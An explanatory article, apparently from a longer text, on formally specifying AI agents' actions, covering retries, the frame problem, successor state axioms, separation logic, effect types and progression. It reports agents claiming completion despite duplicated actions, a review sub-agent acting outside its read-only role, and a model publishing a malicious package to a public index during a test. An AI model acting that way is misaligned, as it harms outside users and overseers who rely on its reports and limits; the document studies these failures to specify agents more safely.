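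The experiments follow the proof closely. Li ran nine models on six simulated services, for 25,930 runs in all, and recorded every effect in a ledger. When a timeout hid a completed action, six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs because they checked before retrying. When the request was still on its way, the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. Duplicates were less common for actions whose results agents could not check (13%) than for those they could check immediately (28%), because agents that could not check usually asked the simulated human operator.

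Waiting helps if delays are short. With delays of 40 seconds to 2 hours, waiting an hour before checking still produced duplicates in 16% of runs. Offering a key on every action that needed one cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred because the agent had sent its first request without a key or had changed the key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to it. In 90% of the main experiment's runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

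Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) are more optimistic about checking. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, a wrapper that checked before every retry cut duplicates in all the settings they tested. Li found that a similar wrapper did not help Claude Opus 5.5, which already checked on its own, and improved the weakest of the four models compared by only 3 percentage points.

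### When agents don't check

The models in *AGIBenchmark* had a different weakness. In 12 of its task families, the agent has to change something, for example by booking a train, issuing a refund or posting an invoice. In one condition, the first call of that operation returns a status such as "submitted" or "pending" and a message that the result is not yet confirmed. Zhu and colleagues ran each task in two hidden versions, one in which the operation had taken effect and one in which it hadn't. The agent sees the same thing in both versions up to and including that reply. Without checking, it will create a duplicate if it retries an operation that took effect, or leave the work undone if it stops after one that didn't. Checking first avoids both errors, and every task provides a tool for it.

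Agents reached the goal in 67 of 180 runs when the operation had taken effect and in 14 of 180 when it had not. With ordinary replies, they reached it in 70 of 180. Agents received the unconfirmed reply in 310 runs. They successfully checked the operation before retrying it in 63 of these, successfully retried it first in 12, and did neither in 235. The operation had not taken effect in 116 of those 235 runs, and the agent reached the goal in none of the 116.

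The event logs don't record what the agents believed, but most of these runs ended with the agent submitting its work, as if "pending" meant "done". That is roughly the opposite of what Li observed in leading models after a timeout. The models were different, since Zhu and colleagues tested open-weight models that fit on a single machine. The replies were different too, because a timeout looks like a failure and "submitted" looks like success. The comparison by hidden version was also exploratory, with one run per model, task and version. The practical lesson is that a specification needs to list "pending" as a separate outcome, paired with both possible states.

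### Changes made by others

So far, the payment service and the disk have changed only in response to the agent. In practice, other people and programs act between the moment the agent reads a value and the moment it uses it. If Env(s, s₁), like the idle relations for separate services, gives the changes that others can make in the meantime, the agent's action really has the relation

    ∃s₁ (Env(s, s₁) ∧ R(s₁, s′))

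Suppose the agent reads that 94 GB of the disk is in use and then deletes the 6 GB cache. If other programs can write at most 1 GB in between, the disk ends up at 89 GB or less, and the guarantee holds. If they can write 2 GB, it may end up at exactly 90 GB, and the guarantee fails. If there is no limit on what they can write, the guarantee can't be proved.

Preconditions need the same treatment. A check made in state s is still good when the action runs only if others cannot make the precondition false:

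    (Pre(s) ∧ Env(s, s₁)) → Pre(s₁)

Some services get around this by offering conditional writes, which check the precondition and make the change in one step (for example, "replace this file if it is still version 7"). The precondition then applies to the state in which the change happens.

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope when a value changes after they have read it. It defines each outside change by an operation on the application's records, the event that triggers the change, what the agent can see of it, and a guard that lets it happen only once. Before any agent runs, a script must complete the task despite the change. This rules out tasks that nobody could pass, which are the testing counterpart of an empty model.

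In one task, the agent books a clinic appointment through a portal that shows a session's location. At a later booking request, the location changes without notice. Kadu and colleagues compared three versions of the confirmation step, with the same change in each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0 of 16 runs when this step showed nothing extra, in 2 of 16 when it showed a reminder and a link to the session's record, and in 15 of 16 when it also showed the current location. When the step showed only the reminder and link, the agent followed the link in only one of the 16 runs.

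In the other task, the agent approves an insurance claim, and the reimbursement limit changes after it has read the policy. The correct amount is

    approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit)

Without help, Claude Opus 5 looked up the policy again each time and approved the right amount in 10 of 10 cases. Claude Sonnet 5 approved the right amount in 1 of 10 cases without help and in 9 of 10 when the approval step showed the current policy. That improvement was statistically significant in its planned test, but not after correcting for all 12 tests in the paper.

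The same model failed every clinic task without help and passed every insurance task. One likely reason is that the insurance instructions mention the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions don't give a similar hint. Since the value changed in every version that Kadu and colleagues compared, their results measure how much showing the new value helps, not how much the change hurts. They suggest that a specifier shouldn't count on the agent to repeat a check. It is safer to include the current value in the confirmation step or build the check into the action itself.

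### Between the first state and the last

A transition relation leaves out everything that happens between its two states. Suppose a tool updates paper.tex by deleting the old file and then writing the new one. The file exists before and after the update but not between the two steps, so a backup program that runs then will miss it.

Some rules apply to intermediate states. In the travel tasks of Zhu and colleagues, holding two tickets for the same leg at any point is a violation, even if the agent later cancels one. Li also counts duplicates that are later reversed, because "a refunded double charge was still charged". A test that compares only final states would miss both the cancelled ticket and the refunded charge.

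A pair of states is enough to specify an action that nobody can observe or interrupt partway. Otherwise the specifier can divide the action into smaller ones, record what happens partway in a history variable, or describe the action as a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ and require a condition M(sᵢ) at every step. The language of Ghallab and colleagues has a field for conditions that must stay true throughout an action.

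An interruption can also turn an intermediate state into the final one. In some of Li's runs, a request to insert several database rows timed out after the service had written the first half. A specification whose only outcomes are "all rows" and "no rows" omits this state, so a proof based on it would not cover the partial insert that the agent then has to repair.

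## Stating what an action leaves alone, and what it changes indirectly

Suppose a file service offers 20 actions, its state has 50 fluents, and each action changes 2 of them. Describing the changes takes 20 × 2 = 40 statements. But in ordinary logic, a fluent that these statements don't mention could have any value after the action. The specifier must also state that each action leaves the other 48 fluents unchanged, which takes another 20 × 48 = 960 statements.

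This is the frame problem of McCarthy and Hayes. Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, puts the worst case higher, at about 2 × A × F statements for A actions and F fluents, or 2,000 for this service, because a true-or-false fluent may need one statement that it stays true and another that it stays false. A new fluent can require a statement for every existing action, even if none of them affects it.

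STRIPS uses a convention to avoid stating what each action leaves unchanged. A specification in logic, however, may describe only part of the state, and it has to derive the same result from its axioms.

### One axiom for each fluent

Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, gave a solution that organizes the specification by fluent instead of by action. Take the fluent exists(n, s), which is true if a file named n exists in situation s. Suppose four actions can affect it: create(n); copy(m, n), which copies file m to the name n; delete(n); and clear(d), which deletes every file in directory d. Write do(a, s) for the situation that follows when the agent performs action a in s, and assume throughout that the action's precondition holds. The effects are:

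    exists(n, do(create(n), s))
    exists(n, do(copy(m, n), s))
    ¬exists(n, do(delete(n), s))
    in(n, d) → ¬exists(n, do(clear(d), s))

The first step is to collect the actions that make the fluent true and those that make it false:

    Adds(a, n)     means   a = create(n) ∨ ∃m (a = copy(m, n))
    Removes(a, n)  means   a = delete(n) ∨ ∃d (a = clear(d) ∧ in(n, d))

The four effects now become two:

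    Adds(a, n)     →  exists(n, do(a, s))
    Removes(a, n)  →  ¬exists(n, do(a, s))

The second step adds an assumption, that these are the only ways in which the fluent can change:

    ¬exists(n, s) ∧ exists(n, do(a, s))  →  Adds(a, n)
    exists(n, s) ∧ ¬exists(n, do(a, s))  →  Removes(a, n)

Formulas like these state which actions could have caused a given change. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* attributes the approach to Andrew Haas in 1987, for a world with one action at a time. It gives the example that if a robot stops holding an object, it must have put the object down. According to *Explanation Closure, Action Closure*, Reiter's contribution was to derive such formulas from descriptions of actions' effects and combine them with those descriptions.

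Combining them is the third step:

    exists(n, do(a, s))  ↔  Adds(a, n) ∨ (exists(n, s) ∧ ¬Removes(a, n))

To check this from left to right, suppose that file n exists after the action. If n didn't exist before, the action must have added it, by the assumption. If n did exist before, the action can't have removed it, since n would then be gone. From right to left, n exists after any action that adds it, and a file that already existed disappears only if the action removes it.

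The result is a successor state axiom. Because it covers every action a, it contains all the frame statements for its fluent. For example, let a be delete(cache) and let n be paper.tex. Two further facts are needed: that delete(...) is never the same action as create(...), copy(...) or clear(...), and that delete(cache) and delete(paper.tex) differ because their arguments do. Both Adds and Removes are then false, and the axiom reduces to

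    exists(paper.tex, do(delete(cache), s))  ↔  exists(paper.tex, s)

which is one of the 960 statements that the specifier no longer has to write.

The file service now needs 50 successor state axioms. Most are short, because together they contain the original 40 effects. One precondition axiom for each action brings the total to 70. Soutchanski leaves out of this count the facts about which actions are distinct, which number on the order of A² but can be generated by a program. Adding an action that changes 2 fluents requires editing 2 axioms, and adding a fluent requires writing 1.

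### What the completeness assumption costs

A missing frame statement leaves some true claims unprovable. Because of the assumption in the second step, a missing effect in a successor state axiom instead makes some false claims provable. For example, if clear(d) is left out of Removes, the axiom implies that every file in a directory remains after the agent clears the directory.

*Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) mistakenly omits an action from one of its successor state axioms. The paper uses these axioms to track legal duties, where paying a fine should settle one obligation and leave other contracts as they were. Its running example is a door. Under the axiom for the fluent *locked*, a door stops being locked only when somebody presses the button with an employee's credential. The example also has an *unlock* action, but the axiom leaves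 it out, so as printed it implies that a locked door is still locked after somebody unlocks it.

The assumption also excludes any change that no named action causes. If a nightly cleanup program can delete paper.tex, the specification must include the cleanup as an action. Otherwise, the proof that the file survives applies only to nights when the program doesn't run.

Reiter's full title calls the solution simple "(sometimes)". Soutchanski explains that the method is restricted to actions that happen one at a time, have a single possible outcome and have no hidden indirect effects, and that it doesn't represent how long they take. Compression has many possible outcomes, so the method doesn't cover it.

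To find the state after an action, a program that uses successor state axioms has to evaluate one for every fluent of interest, including the 48 that stayed the same, and must repeat this for each later action. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, therefore says that these axioms solve the representational frame problem but not the inferential one. In the fluent calculus, a single expression represents the whole state, and the axiom for an action specifies which parts to remove and add. The rest carries over without further inference, much as in STRIPS.

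### Why minimizing change fails

One shortcut is to write only an action's effects and assume that otherwise as little as possible changes. McCarthy proposed doing this with circumscription, the rule that the previous section applied to obstacles. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried it on a small example, now known as the Yale shooting problem. Somebody loads a gun, waits for a while, and shoots a person who was alive at the start.

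Their axioms make the gun loaded after loading and the person dead after a shot from a loaded gun. A further axiom makes facts persist through every event that is not "abnormal" for them:

    holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, e, s)  →  holds(f, result(e, s))

Here ab(f, e, s) means that something about event e in situation s stops fact f from being true. The axioms make a shot from a loaded gun abnormal for the fact that the person is alive. Circumscription then keeps the set of abnormalities as small as possible. Two histories satisfy this:

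| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The only abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Alive, loaded | Alive, loaded | Dead | The shot ends the person's life |
| Unintended | Alive, loaded | Alive, not loaded | Alive | The gun stops being loaded during the wait |

Each of the two histories has one abnormality, and no history has fewer, so both are minimal. Only what is true in both follows from the axioms, so one can prove that the person ends up alive or dead, but not which. Hanks and McDermott found the same result in two other logics for default reasoning, so the fault wasn't specific to circumscription.

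No axiom makes waiting unload a gun. The unintended history replaces a change that has a cause with one that doesn't, and minimization treats the two alike. The same thing could happen with an agent that switches on permanent deletion, waits, and deletes paper.tex. If we assume only that change is minimal, the setting could switch itself off during the wait and the paper could go to the trash, so the agent can't prove that its plan destroys the paper.

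One repair is to prefer histories in which abnormalities occur as late as possible, an idea that Hanks and McDermott credit to Yoav Shoham. It selects the intended history here, since the shot comes after the wait. But they point out that if several years passed before the shot, one could reasonably assume that the gun was no longer loaded. They also object that the conclusion then depends entirely on the preference for late changes, which somebody has to justify on grounds outside the logic.

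Successor state axioms give the right answer without comparing histories:

    loaded(do(a, s))  ↔  a = load ∨ loaded(s)
    alive(do(a, s))   ↔  alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ loaded(s))

Waiting appears in neither axiom, so the gun stays loaded and the person dies. (As in the original example, the gun also stays loaded after the shot.)

Default reasoning recovered from this setback. In 1980, Reiter had proposed the rule that a fact stays true after an action if it is consistent to assume so. Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* describes how this rule remained suspect for years, until work on logic programming and satisfiability solvers vindicated it and made it the basis of important applications. The Yale example rules out only the naive way of combining such a rule with the effects of actions.

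*Embracing Occlusion in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* develops another repair, which is to minimize what is allowed to change rather than what does change. An action "occludes" the fluents it may affect, and all others must keep their values. Waiting occludes nothing, so it can't unload the gun. Compressing a file can occlude its size without determining the new size, whereas a successor state axiom can't directly leave the new value open.

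### Lists of what an operation may modify

Program verifiers use a similar permission, called a modifies list. LARA's course page *Frame Conditions (Modifies Clauses)* gives an example with three variables, x, y and z. A program sets y to 0 and x to 2, then calls a procedure, inc, whose specification guarantees only that y goes up by 1. A verifier that reasons from this specification can prove that y is 1 after the call, but it can't prove that x is still 2, because the specification allows x and z to take any values. The specifier could add that x and z keep their old values, but such additions are long, and every new variable in the program would require another one. The line "modifies y" has the same effect without mentioning x or z.

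In general, if V is the set of all variables and M is the set in the list, the line adds a condition to the transition relation R:

    R(s, s′)  ∧  v′ = v for every v in V − M

For the file service, 20 lists with 2 names each replace the 960 statements. MANTRA's models of tools have the same convention built in.

A list of what an action may change is false if it omits something the action can change. Extra entries are safe, but they mean less can be proved about what stays the same. When a procedure's code is available, a verifier can catch omissions by checking the code against the list. Someone specifying an agent's tools often has only the documentation, so an omission can go unnoticed until a tool changes something that isn't on the list.

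### Aliasing

Even a correct list of variables can fail to protect what it seems to protect. The usual principle, which Hoare's logic supports for simple programs, is the rule of constancy:

    from    {p} c {q}
    infer   {p ∧ r} c {q ∧ r}     if c modifies no variable that occurs in r

Reynolds, in *Separation Logic*, shows how it breaks down when programs use memory addresses. The command [x] := 4 stores 4 in the memory cell at address x. It doesn't assign anything to the variables x and y themselves, so the rule allows this inference:

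    from    {x ↦ −} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 4}
    infer   {x ↦ − ∧ y ↦ 3} [x] := 4 {x ↦ 4 ∧ y ↦ 3}

The formula x ↦ 4 means that the cell at address x contains 4, and x ↦ − means that it contains some value. If x and y are the same address, the conclusion is false because the command has overwritten the 3.

Aliasing means that one thing has two names. On a disk, it can come from hard links or from symbolic links, which redirect one path to another. If the path `backup` redirects to the directory `work`, a tool that empties `work` also empties `backup`, even if its specification lists only `work` as modified.

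If a specification states separately for every pair of structures that they share nothing, the number of statements grows quickly. For 50 structures, it needs 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225. Reynolds illustrates the problem with a program of a few lines that reverses a list. The proof needs a clause stating that two lists don't overlap, and another to protect a third list that the program never uses.

### Separation logic

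O'Hearn, Reynolds and Yang dealt with aliasing by adding a new kind of "and", written ∗, to Hoare's logic. The formula P ∗ Q is true if the memory can be split into two parts with no cell in common, with P true of one part and Q true of the other. For example, x ↦ 4 ∗ y ↦ 3 implies that x and y are different addresses. Specifying that 50 structures share no memory takes 49 uses of ∗, without a separate statement for each pair.

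With ∗ in place of ∧, the failed rule becomes a valid one, the frame rule:

         {p} c {q}
    -------------------
    {p ∗ r} c {q ∗ r}

    where c modifies no variable that occurs free in r

The triple above the line describes only the memory that c uses, which O'Hearn calls its footprint. The r below the line can be any description of the rest of the memory.

The same idea works for directories if we treat stored files as the memory. Let dir(d, A) describe the storage for directory d, when d contains exactly the set of files A. Suppose that clean(work) deletes the files in a set T from work and that the specifier has established

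    {dir(work, A)} clean(work) {dir(work, A − T)}

If r is dir(backup, B), the frame rule gives

    {dir(work, A) ∗ dir(backup, B)}
      clean(work)
    {dir(work, A − T) ∗ dir(backup, B)}

The proof never lists the files in B. If backup leads to work, or if the two directories share data through a hard link, the storage can't be split in the required way, so the precondition is false and the triple guarantees nothing. Somebody therefore has to check that the directories are separate before relying on the result.

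The side condition still matters. Suppose an ordinary variable, `used`, holds the total space in use. Cleaning `work` changes `used`, so r can't include `used = 94`, although r can still describe every file in `backup`.

The rule is sound because a triple in separation logic is stronger than one in Hoare logic. It also requires that c never touch a cell outside the memory that p describes, apart from cells that c itself allocates. In Reynolds's model, a command aborts if it tries to use a cell that isn't there, and a triple is false if c can abort. Suppose c runs with the extra memory that r describes. If it used any of the extra cells, it would have aborted without them, and the original triple would have been false. So c does to its own part what it would have done alone and leaves the extra part unchanged. The argument applies to an agent's tool only if the tool is actually confined to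 its footprint. A formula can't enforce that, so it takes a mechanism such as a sandbox.

Some things are shared on purpose. Reynolds considers a procedure that copies a tree whose branches may have parts in common. The frame rule can't protect one branch while the procedure copies the other, because the branches aren't separate. A specification that promises only a correct copy would even allow the procedure to alter the shared part. His solution is a stronger specification, in which p stands for any property of the original memory:

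    {p ∧ dag(i)} copytree(i; j) {p ∗ tree(j)}

In this simplified notation, dag(i) describes the original at i, which may have shared parts, and tree(j) describes the copy at j, which has no shared parts. Whatever was true of the old memory is still true of it afterwards, and the copy is in new memory. This precisely specifies a read operation that creates something new.

### Effect types

A frame condition about one place doesn't rule out changes elsewhere. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sub-agent of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that was supposed to review a proposed code change without modifying anything. It called an image generator and saved an unrelated image outside the repository. The condition "no file in the repository changes" held throughout, but the review was not read-only.

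ETAS, which appeared in July 2026, is a programming language for agents in which a program declares the kinds of effect that it may have. This technique is called an effect type. The declaration of a reviewing agent, slightly shortened, looks like this:

    agent Reviewer(diff) → Patch  ![Repo.read]

The reviewer takes a description of a change and returns a proposed patch. The list after the exclamation mark is an upper bound on the external operations that can reach the reviewer's caller. The compiler computes a program's bound by combining the bounds of its parts. If one step can request the operations in ε₁ and the next those in ε₂, the two together can request those in ε₁ ∪ ε₂. An image generator that saves files would have to declare an effect such as Image.save. If code in the reviewer called it, the reviewer's effects would exceed [Repo.read], and the compiler would reject the program.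 Each agent also has a list of tools that its language model may call, and ETAS checks the model's proposed calls against that list.

Programs often need to run without real consequences, for instance to preview a patch. In ETAS, a handler can intercept an operation and substitute another response. If a handler intercepts the operations in H and has effects εₕ of its own, a program with effects ε ends up with

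    (ε − H) ∪ εₕ

The handler DryRun intercepts Repo.apply, which writes a patch, and lets the program continue without writing. Repo.apply then disappears from the list of effects, as it would in earlier languages with effect handlers. The list is accurate because nothing is written, but it no longer shows that the program called Repo.apply. If somebody later removes the handler, the same call will change files.

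ETAS therefore keeps a second record, a summary of the requests a program may make, including intercepted ones, and their order. The ReviewOnly rule forbids the reviewer to request Repo.apply, even in a dry run. The ApprovedApply rule requires a request for approval before the first request to write. The compiler compares the possible sequences of requests with the rule. It accepts the program if all sequences comply, rejects it if none do, and otherwise adds a monitor that checks requests as the program runs.

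A program satisfies ApprovedApply once it has asked for approval, even if the answer is no. An ordinary "if" in the program has to check that the answer was yes, and the host system, which carries out the real operations, separately checks permissions. Effect types are also coarser than the other frame conditions in this section. The label Repo.apply doesn't identify which files will change or what they will contain.

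What a labelled operation changes also depends on the system it is connected to. Tan and colleagues describe a security evaluation, reported by Anthropic, in which Claude Mythos 5 was told that it was in an offline simulation. A configuration error had left the internet reachable, and the model published a malicious package to the public Python Package Index, where it affected outside users. An effect type could have recorded that the agent might publish packages, but not that the network was real. In tests by Tan and colleagues, the compiler's checks matched the expected results in every case. The test programs were written in ETAS, so an existing agent such as Codex would need at least an ETAS wrapper around its tools to benefit.

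### Deleting a library

Suppose an agent deletes libpng, a library for reading images. The action removes one file, and every program that uses the library stops working. The ramification problem is how to specify such indirect effects without listing them all for every action.

Writing them out is possible. The fluent works(p) is true if program p would run when started, and a conditional effect covers all the affected programs at once:

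    delete(l):   ¬exists(l)
                 for every p:  when uses(p, l):  ¬works(p)

But clearing a directory, uninstalling a package or disconnecting a drive can also remove a library, so each of these actions needs the same clause. A second program that calls the first breaks too, so the clause has to follow chains of any length. Reiter's method requires listing all indirect effects among the explicit ones. Soutchanski calls that a strong assumption, though dependencies without cycles are manageable.

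The specifier could instead write one constraint that every state must satisfy:

    (works(p) ∧ uses(p, l))  →  exists(l)

Now suppose the editor is a working program that uses libpng. Deleting libpng makes exists(libpng) false, so the new state must change something else to satisfy the constraint. Either the editor stops working, or it keeps working but no longer uses libpng, as if somebody had rewritten it at that moment. Each repair changes one more fluent, so minimizing change doesn't determine which is right. If ten working programs use the library, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of repairs, and only the one in which all ten programs stop working is right.

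On a third reading, the constraint forbids the deletion, as when a package manager blocks the removal of a library that other programs need. The formula is the same whether the constraint describes a consequence or a prohibition, so the specifier has to state separately which one it describes.

Causal rules supply it by having a direction:

    uses(p, l) ∧ ¬exists(l)   causes   ¬works(p)
    calls(q, p) ∧ ¬works(p)   causes   ¬works(q)

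After the direct effect, one applies the rules until nothing further changes. They can make works(p) false but never uses(p, l), so only one of the 1,024 possibilities remains. *Embracing Occlusion in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* similarly distinguishes causal constraints, which allow the affected fluent to change, from acausal ones, which only exclude states. The rules need the same completeness assumption as successor state axioms, but about causes. Reinstalling the library also leaves the editor broken unless another rule makes it work again.

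In *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs*, Sharafi and Shahbazi (2026) derive indirect effects instead of having actions update them. A knowledge graph consists of stored facts about individual things and an ontology, which is a set of general statements about classes and relations. In their method, an action deletes and inserts only stored facts, and a reasoning program derives whatever else follows. In one of their examples, a person is cleared to enter a laboratory exactly when that person is trained and has a pass. No action sets "cleared" directly. If an action trains somebody who already has a pass, the new state entails that they are cleared.

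For the library, the ontology could state that anything that uses a missing component is broken. Deleting libpng would insert the fact that it is missing, and the reasoner would derive that the editor and any other program known to use it are broken. Reinstalling the library would delete the fact that it is missing, and the conclusion would no longer follow. Sharafi and Shahbazi prove that the indirect effects of an action are exactly what the updated state entails and that nothing changes without a cause.

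If the graph also stores the fact that the editor works, and the ontology states that nothing both works and is broken, the updated state is inconsistent. The method reports the inconsistency and leaves the specifier to decide which stored fact the action should have deleted. This is safer than picking a repair at random, but the specifier has to distinguish carefully between stored and derived facts. For example, deleting the fact "cleared" doesn't revoke somebody's clearance while the training and the pass remain, because the reasoner derives the fact again from them.

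Deriving the consequences can also be slow. Checking consistency in this ontology language is decidable, but the worst-case time grows at least exponentially with the size of the knowledge base. Sharafi and Shahbazi designed their tools for reasoners that update earlier conclusions instead of starting over. Five reasoners gave identical results on their six benchmarks, but the updating modes they could test gave wrong answers to some checks after an action removed facts. Until such modes are reliable, recomputing the consequences from scratch after each deletion is safer.

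## Updating a description when much is unknown

If an agent knows the old value of everything it changes, it can update its description of the state by replacing the old values with new ones. But often the agent knows only that one of two things is true before it changes one of them.

### An archive with one copy or two

Let archived(f) mean that the archive currently holds a copy of file f. Suppose a damaged backup log shows that last night's job copied paper.tex or the cache, or both. The agent knows nothing else about the archive, so its description is

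    archived(paper.tex) ∨ archived(cache)

where ∨ means "or". The agent then runs a tool that erases any archive copy of paper.tex and does nothing if there isn't one. Afterwards, ¬archived(paper.tex) is true.

The obvious update is to keep the old sentence and add the new one. Together, however, they imply archived(cache), which may be false:

| Copies in the archive before | Copies in the archive after |
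|---|---|
| Only paper.tex | None |
| Only the cache | The cache |
| Both | The cache |

The old sentence was true before the erasure but may be false after it. An agent that relied on the wrong conclusion could delete the cache from the disk, believing that a copy existed.

The same reasoning would have been correct if the agent had only searched the archive and found no copy of paper.tex. It could then have ruled out the first and third rows, leaving only the cache. Erasing changes the possibilities rather than eliminating them. The agent adds the same sentence to its description in both cases, so it has to keep track of whether it discovered the fact or made it true.

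### Forgetting

The correct update first removes whatever the agent knew about the fact that the action changes. Logicians call this forgetting. Soutchanski (2025), in *Lecture 2*, traces the operation to George Boole in the 1850s, and Lin and Reiter introduced it to research on actions in 1994. To forget a fact p in a sentence φ, write φ once with p set to true and once with p set to false, and join the two with "or":

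    forget(φ, p)  =  φ[p := true] ∨ φ[p := false]

In the example, φ is the sentence about the archive and p is archived(paper.tex). Writing C for archived(cache), we get

    (true ∨ C) ∨ (false ∨ C)  =  true ∨ C  =  true

The sentence "true" carries no information, so none of the old knowledge remains. Adding the action's effect gives the new description, ¬archived(paper.tex), which is all that the three rows of the table have in common.

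Forgetting sometimes removes less. Suppose the agent also knows that the job never copies paper.tex without copying the logs. If we write P for archived(paper.tex) and L for archived(logs), its knowledge is (P ∨ C) ∧ (P → L). Setting P to true leaves L, and setting it to false leaves C, so the result is L ∨ C. The agent still knows that the archive holds the logs or the cache. If it had instead deleted every sentence that mentions paper.tex, it would have lost this.

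The method also works for sentences about an unlimited number of files. Suppose the agent knows that the archive has a copy of every file in the directory `work`:

    ∀f (in(f, work) → archived(f))

To isolate the fact about paper.tex, we replace archived(f) with an equivalent formula:

    (f = paper.tex ∧ archived(paper.tex)) ∨ (f ≠ paper.tex ∧ archived(f))

Setting archived(paper.tex) to true and to false, and joining the results, gives

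    ∀f ((in(f, work) ∧ f ≠ paper.tex) → archived(f))

The agent has lost one instance of a general rule and kept the rest. By contrast, forgetting archived(paper.tex) removes all the information in "At least one file has a copy", because paper.tex may have been the only file with a copy.

The equality in the replacement formula also takes care of aliases. If the agent knows archived(draft) but not whether `draft` is another name for paper.tex, forgetting archived(paper.tex) gives

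    draft = paper.tex ∨ archived(draft)

so the copy of `draft` is still there unless the two names refer to the same file.

Soutchanski describes the whole update as forgetting obsolete facts and then adding new effects. This order works for erasure, which makes the fact false whatever it was before. If the new value depends on the old one, the specifier has to write down the connection before forgetting the old value. For example, suppose the agent knows that the draft or the report is public, and it uses a tool that switches the draft's setting to the opposite. Its knowledge before forgetting is

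    (public(draft) ∨ public(report)) ∧ (public′(draft) ↔ ¬public(draft))

Forgetting the old fact public(draft) leaves public′(draft) → public(report), which means that if the draft is public now, so is the report. An agent that forgot the old fact first would have lost this implication.

### Progression

Let K be the agent's knowledge about the state before an action, and let E be the successor state axioms for that action, which connect the new values to the old ones. The progression of K through the action is the result of forgetting all the old values in K ∧ E. A sentence about the new state follows from the progression exactly when it follows from K ∧ E, so the agent can discard the old description without losing any information about the new state or later ones.

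Lin and Reiter showed in *How to Progress a Database II* (1995) that STRIPS can be understood as a way of computing progression. If a description is only a list of known facts, forgetting a fact means deleting it from the list, and the add list supplies the new ones. But the original STRIPS allowed any formula in its world model. There, an operator that deletes archived(paper.tex) and adds its negation leaves the "or" sentence in place, which is the mistake in the archive example.

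An agent can avoid forgetting altogether by working backwards, as with weakest preconditions. Erasing the copy of paper.tex doesn't affect archived(cache), so archived(cache) is true afterwards exactly when it was true before. The original "or" sentence doesn't imply that archived(cache) was true before, so the agent correctly doesn't conclude that it is true afterwards.

If an agent works backwards, then after 10,000 actions it has to take each new question back through all 10,000. Liu and Lakemeyer (2009), in *On First-Order Definability and Computability of Progression for Local-Effect Actions and Beyond*, consider this unmanageable for a robot that operates for a long time. Progression updates the description once per action, but they list three requirements for it to be practical: the agent must be able to compute the new description efficiently, the description must not grow much, and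 the agent must still be able to answer questions from it.

### When first-order logic is not enough

In 1997 Lin and Reiter proved that progression needs second-order logic in general. First-order logic, which this article has used so far, can express that something is true of every file or of some file. Second-order logic can also express that some set of files, or some relation between files, has a given property.

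The update has to consider sets of files because an action can change a fluent for every file at once. To forget a single fact, we only have to try two values, true and false, but forgetting a whole fluent requires trying every set of files for which it might have been true.

Suppose each file is on server 1 or server 2, and the agent knows that paired files are always on different servers. If on1(x) means that x is on server 1, this is

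    ∀x ∀y (paired(x, y) → (on1(x) ↔ ¬on1(y)))

The agent then moves all the files to server 1 without changing the pairs. It no longer knows where any file used to be, but it still knows something about the pairs, which is that one could divide the files into two groups with no pair inside either group:

    ∃R ∀x ∀y (paired(x, y) → (R(x) ↔ ¬R(y)))

This sentence is second-order because R stands for a set of files. To express the same condition in first-order logic, we need infinitely many sentences: one to state that no three files form a ring in which each is paired with the next, another to state that no five do, and so on for every odd number.

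In this example an infinite list would be enough. Lin and Reiter also considered a simpler definition of progression that always stays within first-order logic, but they suspected that it could lose information. *How to progress a database III* (Vassos and Levesque, 2013) confirmed this with an example. It also proved that the simpler definition gives correct answers for a large class of questions.

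The need for second-order logic is a practical problem because no program can find a proof of every conclusion that follows from second-order sentences. Such programs exist for first-order sentences, although they may run forever when the conclusion doesn't follow. An agent with a second-order description may therefore have information it can't use.

### Local actions and wildcards

Progression is much easier if an action has local effects, meaning that it changes only facts about things named in the call. For example, erasing the copy of paper.tex can change archived(paper.tex) but not archived(cache). Liu and Lakemeyer proved that progressing any first-order description through a local-effect action gives another first-order description, which a program can compute.

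A wildcard delete doesn't have local effects, because the command `rm *.log` removes every file whose name ends in .log without naming any of them. Two wider classes cover many actions of this kind. In both, an action may change a fluent for any number of unnamed things. In a normal action, the conditions for these sweeping changes may mention only fluents that the action doesn't itself change in a sweeping way. In an acyclic action, they may mention such fluents too, provided that the dependencies don't form a loop and the conditions have a suitable form. Here is how some ordinary actions fall:

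| Action | What it changes | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the archive copy of paper.tex | One fact about paper.tex | Local-effect |
| Send a document to a named person | One fact about that person and document | Local-effect |
| Delete every file whose name ends in .log | Whether each such file exists | Normal |
| Send a document to a mailing list | Whether each subscriber has received it | Normal |
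| Clear a directory | Whether each file in it exists, and whether it is in the directory | Acyclic |
| Copy everything from `work` to `backup` | Which files are in `backup` | None of these |

The last action fails because the new values of the fluent in(f, d) depend on its old values for another directory, which makes a loop of length one. The specifier can avoid the loop by using two fluents, in_work(f) and in_backup(f). The action then changes only in_backup(f), under a condition that mentions only in_work(f), so it is normal.

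An action can also be non-local even if it changes very little. Deleting a file name lowers the link count of the data behind it, but that data isn't one of the call's arguments. Adding the data object as an argument solves this, as extra parameters did in STRIPS, but the agent then has to find out which object the name refers to.

The two wider classes also limit what the agent may know beforehand. Its knowledge about each fluent that changes in a sweeping way must consist of rules such as "if a file is in `work`, it exists" or "if a file exists, it has an owner". The sentence about paired files mentions on1 twice and doesn't have this form. That is why moving all the files to one server led to second-order logic, even though the move is a simple action.

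### How large the description becomes

An update is of little use if the new description is too large to work with. Claßen and Liu (2026), in *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression*, proved that a local-effect action leads to a description of size

    O(2ᶜ (n + m))

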